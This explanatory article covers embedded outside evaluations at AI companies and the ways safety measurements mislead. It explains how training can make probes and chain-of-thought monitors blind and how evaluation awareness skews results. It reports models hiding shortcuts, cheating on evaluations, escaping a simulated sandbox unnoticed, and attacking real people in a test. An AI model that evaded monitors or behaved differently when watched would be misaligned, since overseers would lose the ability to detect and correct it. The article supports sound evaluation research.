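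The pilot showed that a single outsider can find faults the company had missed, and Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of hearing about it. But METR's published account describes no test of whether staff respond properly to alerts, and no procedure for raising a problem that Anthropic declined to fix. Anthropic received a 26-page report, some METR staff received a redacted version, and the public received a general description. Readers therefore have to trust METR that the vulnerabilities were not severe, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic.

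After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate what its agents had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators planned two days on site in July and August but needed six. They used the extra days to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first was too limited. This would have been harder for investigators working from a fixed set of files.

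The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. Reading the message board alone would take one person 83 working weeks at ten seconds per entry. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and were often unreliable. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

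METR and Redwood concluded that one of the models' main motives was to find out how the software that scored them worked. But they couldn't query the model, so they couldn't test that explanation by repeating the situation with small changes. Their conclusion depends on what the agents wrote at the time and on how well other AI agents summarised it.

### The promises of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access. He promised the team desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk-assessment staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access", and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

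METR's work on Anthropic has already affected public debate. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a November report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up development of new models. The report made some people in the field worry about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample versions of the model from different points in training. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of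 OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire will use its own tools to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. This comes closest to what the evaluator in the invented case needs, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but a public report on whether OpenAI's own probes work would be a different project.

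### Apollo's claim-based method

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo has the developer state specific safety claims, which the evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this approach as a general design and warns that evaluations may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if nobody acts on the findings.

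Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
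- The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The pilot at OpenAI follows this list closely. The method makes it harder for a company to answer a question about safety with an impressive but irrelevant number. In the invented example, the developer would have to say what claim the 0.4% figure is meant to support. The evaluator would need the probe's error rates and a complete set of records to check a claim that the model rarely lies to staff, but could check a claim that the software flagged 200 transcripts just by counting them.

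No sample of transcripts can prove that subversion never happened, though one clear case would disprove that claim. The fourth claim therefore supports the third, because a record with no detected attempts is weak evidence that none occurred unless the company would probably have detected one. An evaluator who can examine only one of the four claims may be unable to say much about the others.

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

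In November, OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models and training data for the first stage of the work. Each side could interpret "selected" differently, so an agreement would do better to name the models and training runs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right that Apollo negotiated to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, Apollo might have had to keep quiet about the narrower scope.

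### Employee-like access in practice

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise even before Apollo complained. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

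That rule is a serious limit because the employees most worth hearing from may be ones management overlooked or deliberately left off the list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But evaluators can't ask to speak to someone they have never heard of, and reading internal messages is one way to learn who knows what.

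In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's commitment, which Mowshowitz reads as a sign that the company is retreating from it.

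Even with more access, an evaluator could come away with nothing better than the company's own figures. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the results of embedded assessments are useful. In the invented case, an evaluator could work in the building for months and see the 0.4% on an internal dashboard every day without learning how many lies the probe misses. To find that out, they would have to test the probe on cases with known answers.

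### Who can remove what from a report

Companies differ in how much control they keep over what evaluators publish. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without needing their approval. METR still left out some supporting context and did not tell readers about each omission. Amodei has proposed that companies be allowed to redact only certain kinds of sensitive information, and never a finding just because it is unfavourable.

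| Assessment | What stays out of the public report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | The details in the 26-page report | General results |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Any non-public information OpenAI chooses to redact, apart from an agreed description of the scope and terms | How much the redactions matter |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them |
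| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information that OpenAI asks to redact; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Amodei's proposal | Information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties | That redactions affected its conclusions, if Anthropic adopts the terms Charnock and colleagues recommend |

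Even a narrow right to redact commercially sensitive information can remove a lot, because almost anything about how a company trains its models is commercially sensitive. A ban on redacting unfavourable findings doesn't help much if the company can redact the evidence for them, since readers would have to take the published conclusions on trust. The right to describe the effect of redactions therefore matters. If an evaluator can write "we cannot show the data behind this conclusion", readers can better judge how much weight to give it, and repeated statements of that kind would embarrass the company.

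Apollo also faces limits on publishing what employees tell it. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it independently. In the invented case, suppose Apollo worked under the same terms and an engineer mentioned that the team had raised the probe's threshold to reduce the number of flags. If the company declined to confirm this, Apollo would need other proof, such as the code's change history. Without it, Apollo could report only that the company had declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions.

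The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. It also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

Transluce's terms would have a greater effect on the invented case. If the 50,000 transcripts came from a model that the company used only internally, Transluce could not publish anything about the results. The Safety and Security Committee would receive the complete findings, so someone with authority over OpenAI would know. But the company's most capable models are often internal, and the public would learn about them only after release, if at all.

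Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which would let a company stop publication altogether while still disclosing that an assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also make published reports less informative, because readers would see only the assessments that companies chose not to block.

### Independence from the company

In September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators with full editorial control and no significant commercial business with AI companies. It asks companies to host several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree. Under its conditions, evaluators would have the same access as highly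 privileged employees, be able to speak to staff one to one, and have unfiltered contact with the board. Companies would not be able to punish them for unwelcome findings by suing them or cutting off their funding.

OpenAI's programme meets some of these conditions. It includes four organisations with different specialities. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can go directly to the board's safety committee. By Von Arx's account, the programme falls well short on access to staff.

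Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He thinks the new arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If so, the work may be useful to OpenAI's researchers, but it wouldn't count as an independent assessment under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions.

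Career prospects, as well as money, can put pressure on evaluators. Few people have the skills for this work, and they move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason to be lenient with it. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods before evaluators can join the company they assessed or one of its competitors, and OpenAI's rules for the pilots also include such periods. Charnock and colleagues advise against excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few people would be left, and put more weight on disclosing conflicts of interest.

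### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time and deny being the source of a press leak. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

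The letter gives only the researchers' side, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had good grounds. A company needs to control what its employees tell outsiders, and cooperating with an evaluator doesn't entitle anyone to ignore its rules. But even justified dismissals like these can discourage colleagues from cooperating with evaluators. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now lead to dismissal, employees have to guess what is allowed. Employees who are unsure may decide it is safest to tell evaluators nothing.

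Written rules could help by stating what employees may discuss with an embedded evaluator and protecting those who follow them. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar protection for evaluators. Companies would promise not to sue over tests within the agreed scope, and agreements would preserve the right to report serious wrongdoing to the authorities.

### Security, secrets and lawsuits

Companies have reason to be careful with embedded evaluators, who may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the assessment and learn things that would be valuable to a competitor. Internal messages are especially awkward to share because a single channel can mix safety concerns with business plans and personal information. These risks better justify withholding particular channels than refusing access to all of them.

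Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for access to public AI models. The theft of a key to an unreleased model, or to its internals, would be much more serious. This risk comes mainly from remote access, because evaluators who work on company laptops in company offices don't need to hold such keys on their own systems. Concern about theft is therefore a reason to have evaluators work inside the company.

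Legal exposure is harder to deal with. An evaluator's records can become evidence in a lawsuit. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company can avoid this risk by refusing to host evaluators, so if hosting stays voluntary, the more open companies could end up worse off than their rivals.

### What the law requires

Embedded assessments are still voluntary, though some rules already require other kinds of outside scrutiny. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, but the Code doesn't define how much access is appropriate.

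Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the relevant section of the law. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. California's SB 53 deals more directly with companies' internal use of their models. Developers must send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, by default every three months, but they write the summaries themselves.

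An auditor checking compliance in Illinois might confirm that the developer in the invented case had published its framework and followed the required procedures without ever running the deception probe. Charnock and colleagues expect that reporting serious problems to a government will be hard to arrange while companies can decline to take part. For now, an evaluator who wants to test the probe needs the developer's consent.

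## How a measuring tool can give a false reading

Even an evaluator with full access to the deception probe can get a false reading from it. The share of transcripts that a probe flags is

f = p·s + (1 − p)·a

where p is the share of transcripts that really contain deception, s is the share of deceptive transcripts the probe catches, and a is the share of honest transcripts it flags by mistake. The developer in the invented case reports only f, which is 0.4%. That would be the result if 0.5% of transcripts were deceptive and the probe caught 60% of them, with false alarms on 0.1% of the rest. It would also be the result if 2% were deceptive and the probe caught only a fifth of them, with no false alarms at all. Anything that changes s or a without the evaluator's knowledge can therefore make a model look more or less honest than it is. A correct f can mislead too, if the model behaves differently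 in the transcripts than elsewhere, or if the developer picked this f from several.

### Explanations that show what the owner wants

Researchers first studied this problem in simpler models, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The tools LIME and SHAP explain such a model's decision by making many altered copies of a person's record, running the model on each, and working out which details changed the answer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) noticed that the altered copies often look unlike any real person's record, so a model can treat them differently. They built models that judged real people purely by race or gender, and the tools often attributed the decisions to harmless details.

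A company can also mislead people without changing the model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that explains its model by publishing a short list of rules that gives nearly the same decisions. Many lists fit the model about equally well, but some look much fairer than others, so the company can search for a fair-looking one and publish it, which the paper calls fairwashing. Goyal and colleagues treat their swapped-answer task as a form of fairwashing because the developer in that task also supplies evidence that doesn't reflect what the model does.

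Feature visualisation was a popular tool for image models. It generates the picture that most strongly activates one part of a network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the tool produced pictures of the researchers' choosing, while the networks handled ordinary photographs as before. They also found that unaltered networks processed the generated pictures quite differently from photographs. This second finding matters more to an evaluator who trusts the developer, because it means the tool can mislead even without tampering.

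LIME, SHAP and feature visualisation all examine a model using artificial inputs, so their results apply to real inputs only if the model works the same way on both. An evaluator can test this directly. If, according to an explanation, race played no part in a decision, the evaluator can change only the race on some real records and see whether the decisions change.

A probe avoids this weakness because it reads activations from the model's ordinary work. But it can miss kinds of deception that were not in its labelled examples, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors often did.

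This weakness can be hard to notice. When trained on more than about 560 transcripts, the detectors that read hidden layers got worse at catching new kinds of lies, while their scores on the familiar kind kept rising. A developer that tests its probe only on the kind of lie used in training would see steady improvement and might report it in good faith. The evaluator should therefore ask for results on a kind of lie that was not in the training data, and be suspicious if there are none.

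Sparse autoencoders have a different problem. Their output looks convincing even when it means little. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applied them to language models whose weights were random, so the models had learned nothing. Automatic scoring rated the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those of trained models. A feature with a sensible name is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that concept.

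The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points. In one large example, only about 30% of the features matched. An evaluator might therefore be shown an autoencoder with no feature for deceiving users when another, trained with a different random seed, would have one. This could happen without the developer hiding anything, but a developer that wanted to hide something could train several autoencoders and show the most reassuring one.

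An evaluator can guard against this by repeating the measurement with a second probe or autoencoder, trained from a different random seed, and by running the same tool on a model with random weights. A result that disappears with the second tool, or that also appears in the random model, is weak evidence.

### Training that wears out the instrument

Developers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to check whether it is misbehaving. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which training made this reasoning less informative. Google meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts in its work, but in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too.

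Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any product. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

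Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by the same 26%, to 1,260. It would have mentioned 888 of them in its reasoning at the start and 801 at the end. A monitor that reads the reasoning and catches every shortcut the model mentions would therefore record a 10% drop, which looks like an improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts. The number the monitor missed would have quadrupled, from 112 to 459.

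Google also did a comparable run in which the process that scored the model no longer had access to the written reasoning. In that run, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall. However, one small run doesn't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

The reason is easiest to see from the reward. If a developer penalises flags from a monitor, training pushes the model towards higher values of

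reward = task score − λ × flag

where flag is 1 if the monitor flags the work and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way that the monitor doesn't pick up. Both earn the same reward for the penalised part, and if the shortcut raises the task score, misbehaving unnoticed earns more. In terms of the earlier formula, f goes down, but an evaluator can't tell whether p fell (less deception) or s fell (less detection). Before training, the flag was evidence about behaviour because the model had no reason to produce one pattern rather than another. Afterwards, a clean result is partly just a sign that the training worked. Google gives its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

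Training can also make a probe give false readings. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded language models for evading probes. Some kinds of probe lost most of their ability to detect the targeted behaviour, while others still detected it well. An evaluator therefore needs to find out whether a model's training could have made a probe unreliable, rather than assume that it has.

In the invented case, the evaluator should ask whether the deception probe's scores ever affected training, even indirectly. A developer might use the probe to throw out bad training examples, or train five versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags. Either practice puts less pressure on the probe than a direct penalty does, and the staff involved may not think of it as training on the probe, but it would still make the 0.4% figure less informative.

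The clearest sign that training has made a tool unreliable is that its readings differ from those of a tool that was not used in training. Google noticed the problem because it could compare what the model wrote with what its solutions looked like. Developers can plan for this by keeping one probe or monitor out of training, and an evaluator can ask for its results. If the probe used in training shows a sharp fall in deception and the held-back one shows no fall, the evaluator should trust the held-back one.

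Measuring tools can also get worse simply because models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

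One such property is a model's need to write things down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models AISI had tested before could only do this with problems that take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning covers less of what such a model is doing, even if its software hasn't changed since the spring. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. But an evaluator should check which model a monitor's detection rate came from, because a rate measured on last year's model is probably too high for this year's.

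### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to 凤凰网, AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

The 96% counts runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. A model can do that without changing its behavior, either because it decides it isn't being tested or because it would behave the same way in a test. Still, an evaluator is left with very few runs in which the possibility never came up.

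Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests on such a model and finds no misconduct. That would normally give 95% confidence that the rate of misconduct is below 0.3%. But if the model considered that it was being tested in 960 of the runs, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. With no misconduct in 40 runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. The other 960 runs still have some value, but how much depends on how far awareness of testing changes the model's behaviour, which is hard to measure.

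The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's chain of thought. The model took more covert actions when they removed signs that it was aware of being tested, and fewer when they added such signs. This suggests that some of its good behaviour in the tests depended on its belief that it was being tested.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* looked at cases in which Gemini took undesired actions even though it had described the situation as contrived in its reasoning. Sometimes this reasoning made the undesired actions more likely. Gemini tended to treat the test as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every model would behave a little worse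 outside the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The paper investigates an AISI security test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The recommendation seems right, because a model that is too quick to decide nothing is real is dangerous.

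Good behaviour is harder to interpret. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer Claude models did better in the replays, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training, or from the models recognising the test more often. An outside evaluator with only the scores has little chance of settling the question if two organisations with this much access can't agree.

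Interpretability tools can help somewhat. On Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much test awareness had affected what the model did. The score was 6 or more, meaning that the internal readings linked awareness to a specific choice, in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that 43% of the transcripts are questionable but can't adjust the results for it. The 43% also can't be compared directly with AISI's 96%, because it comes from different tests and counts only transcripts where awareness affected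 the model's choices.

Internal readings matter more if models stop mentioning that they suspect a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, says that such readings showed a Mythos model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. An evaluator who searched the transcripts for phrases like "this may be a test" would have missed it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

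Sometimes the best an evaluator can do is decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no severe misalignment. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. A less careful evaluator could have published the same results as evidence that the model was aligned.

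Evaluators can also try to make tests harder to recognise, and then measure whether they succeeded. AISI built software that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. To make the tasks realistic, it ran summaries of anonymous tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code. If a model still suspects a test, the suspicion probably comes from the surroundings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applied AISI's methods to four models and examined how often they distinguished tests from real use without prompting, and how well they could when they tried. If a model can't distinguish tests from real use even when it tries, its test scores are much better evidence about ordinary use.

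The 50,000 transcripts in the invented case come from real work, so the model had less reason to suspect a test. The probe may not have been tested under the same conditions. If the developer measured its detection rate on staged lies and the model recognised the staging, the model's activations may have differed from those of a real lie. The model may also know that the company monitors its staff's conversations. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网.

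### Choosing which result to report

A report in which every measurement is correct can still mislead if the developer made many measurements and published only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that this had happened on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into scores.

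The site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Academic labs had none from January to March 2025, the period Singh and colleagues examined.

Each score contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. If a company tests N versions and their scores are β̂₁ to β̂ₙ, then the score it publishes is the largest of them, and

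E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

for any single version k. On average, then, the best of several scores is higher than the score of one version tested once, even if all the versions are equally good.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. The 17-point gap is unremarkable, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers acknowledge that many of them work at Cohere, a company that competes on the same ranking, but the experiment with identical copies is convincing regardless.

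Companies have good reasons to test several versions before a release, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development, but its score exaggerates how good it is. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish the scores of all versions, including private ones, and not let companies withdraw them. They also suggest limiting private versions, for example to three per company at a time.

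The same effect is larger in a typical safety test, because the test sets are small. Suppose a model breaks a rule in exactly 5% of cases, and its developer measures this on 20 separate sets of 200 items. The average set contains 10 failures, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. The chance that any one set contains 5 failures or fewer is only 6.2%. But the chance that at least one of the 20 sets does is

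1 − (1 − 0.062)²⁰ ≈ 72%

The best of the 20 sets most often contains 4 or 5 failures, a failure rate of 2% to 2.5%. The developer could publish that figure, describe the 200 items accurately and hand over every answer. An evaluator who checked those items would find nothing wrong. All 20 sets together would give a figure within about 0.7 percentage points of the true 5%.

| Sets of 200 items measured | Chance that the best one shows 2.5% or less |
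|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 50 | 96% |

Luck of this kind matters much less for the 0.4% in the invented case, because 50,000 transcripts is a large sample. If the developer had drawn 20 separate samples of 50,000 and reported the one with the fewest flags, it would typically have reported about 174 flags instead of 200, or 0.35%. The greater danger comes from choices that can change the count substantially, such as the probe's threshold and version, the months covered and the teams whose transcripts were included.

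The choice of denominator can also make a result misleading. In one AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made, 45% succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. With those included, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A company could quote whichever figure suited its argument, but the 45% is better for judging the monitor and the 16% for judging the model, at least with its safeguards off, as they were here.

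An evaluator usually can't see the results that a developer left out, but can look for signs that some are missing. A round number of transcripts suggests that somebody chose where to stop. A period that begins just after an incident, or a threshold of 0.83 instead of 0.8, also suggests a deliberate choice. The most useful question is how many times the developer ran the measurement, and with what settings. If the developer says it ran the measurement once, the records of computer use should show only one run.

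### Telling manipulation from drift and error

Building explanations like those of Slack and colleagues takes deliberate effort, as does searching for a fair-looking list of rules. Selective reporting requires someone to choose what to report, but that person need not be dishonest. An engineer who adjusts a threshold until the flags "look sensible" may believe they are fixing the probe. Training can make an instrument unreliable by accident, as happened at Google. Evaluation awareness is the only one of these distortions that requires neither dishonesty nor a mistake by staff. A capable language model can recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test.

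Models can also cheat without any help from their developers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test seems to have an ability that it may lack, which can make it look more dangerous than it is.

The direction of errors can help show whether they were accidental, because honest mistakes should sometimes make the company look worse. If an evaluator finds six faults in how a developer counted its flags, and all six lowered the count, accident is an unlikely explanation. If the faults were independent and equally likely to raise or lower the count, all six would lower it about once in 64 times.

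An evaluator can check for drift in a probe's past results. If the probe worked on last year's model but misses lies on this year's, its results should show a decline between the two, often when the company changed the model or the training. The evaluator can rerun the probe on old transcripts, with the old model's activations, to see whether the probe itself has changed. If the scores are the same as before, the likely cause is the new model, and the developer needs to train a new probe.

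The evaluator doesn't have to prove intent before setting a figure aside. Suppose the engineer in the invented case explains that the team raised the threshold in March because staff complained about false alarms. Even if that is true, the evaluator can ask for the count at the old threshold and read a sample of the transcripts that only the old threshold would have flagged. If most are harmless, the change was an improvement, but if many contain lies, the 0.4% figure is too low.

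## Testing the tool and confirming which model it measured

An evaluator can measure how well a deception probe works by running it on transcripts whose contents they already know. The result applies to the 0.4% figure only if the same model, probe and threshold produced both. A developer could, by mistake or on purpose, connect the evaluator to a different model, a compressed copy, or a version tuned to do well in tests.

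### Committing to a model before the test

The developer can start by handing over hashes of the weights, the probe and the threshold. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing system for companies that sell access to models, the provider publishes a hash of its model and then faces random audits. A hash identifies a particular set of weights but doesn't show which product uses them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) therefore calls for a separate identity check whenever the company that runs the model also registers it. In the invented case, the evaluator would want other evidence that staff were talking to the model with that hash, such as deployment records from the same dates.

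The developer also has to commit before it sees the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model whose training data was designed around a known audit set can pass the audit with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, because the audited model was the one behind the commitment. Six of nine published schemes for certifying models were at least partly vulnerable. A developer that had seen the lies in an evaluator's test could likewise train its probe on them, commit to that probe and pass.

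### Comparing two sets of outputs

Statistical tests can check a model's identity using only its replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected replies to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from the service under test. They then calculated

MMD = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

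Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar replies are between two sets with how similar they are within each set. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions where they have the same token. If one model produced both sets, replies are about as similar between the sets as within them, so the MMD is close to zero. To find out how large an MMD chance alone could produce, the evaluator can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time.

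With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, with false alarms 5% of the time. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (access points that each serve one model) at nine companies, for less than $1 per audit. All were supposed to serve Meta's Llama models, but 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

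A provider can avoid detection by substituting another model for only some of the replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the same test did no better than chance when a compressed copy wrote 20% of the replies. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style also failed to tell compressed models from the originals. Asking the model its name didn't help either, because a system prompt can tell it to call itself Llama. Token probabilities are a stronger signal, but the provider can withhold them, and the evaluator needs a copy of the real model for comparison.

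Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution. It runs each reply through a copy of the claimed model and calculates

z = (surprisal of the reply − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is high when the model assigns low probability to the reply's tokens. Legitimate changes to settings tend to shift the scores of all replies together, so the test first corrects for the shift and then counts the replies with z above 3. The test raised false alarms in at most 7% of audits on each of 26 ordinary services. The table shows how often it detected substitution for Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests at each service's default settings.

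| Model that secretly answers some requests | Detection when it answers 5% | Detection when it answers 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 74% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, run by an outside company | 19% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its own developer | 0% | 0% |

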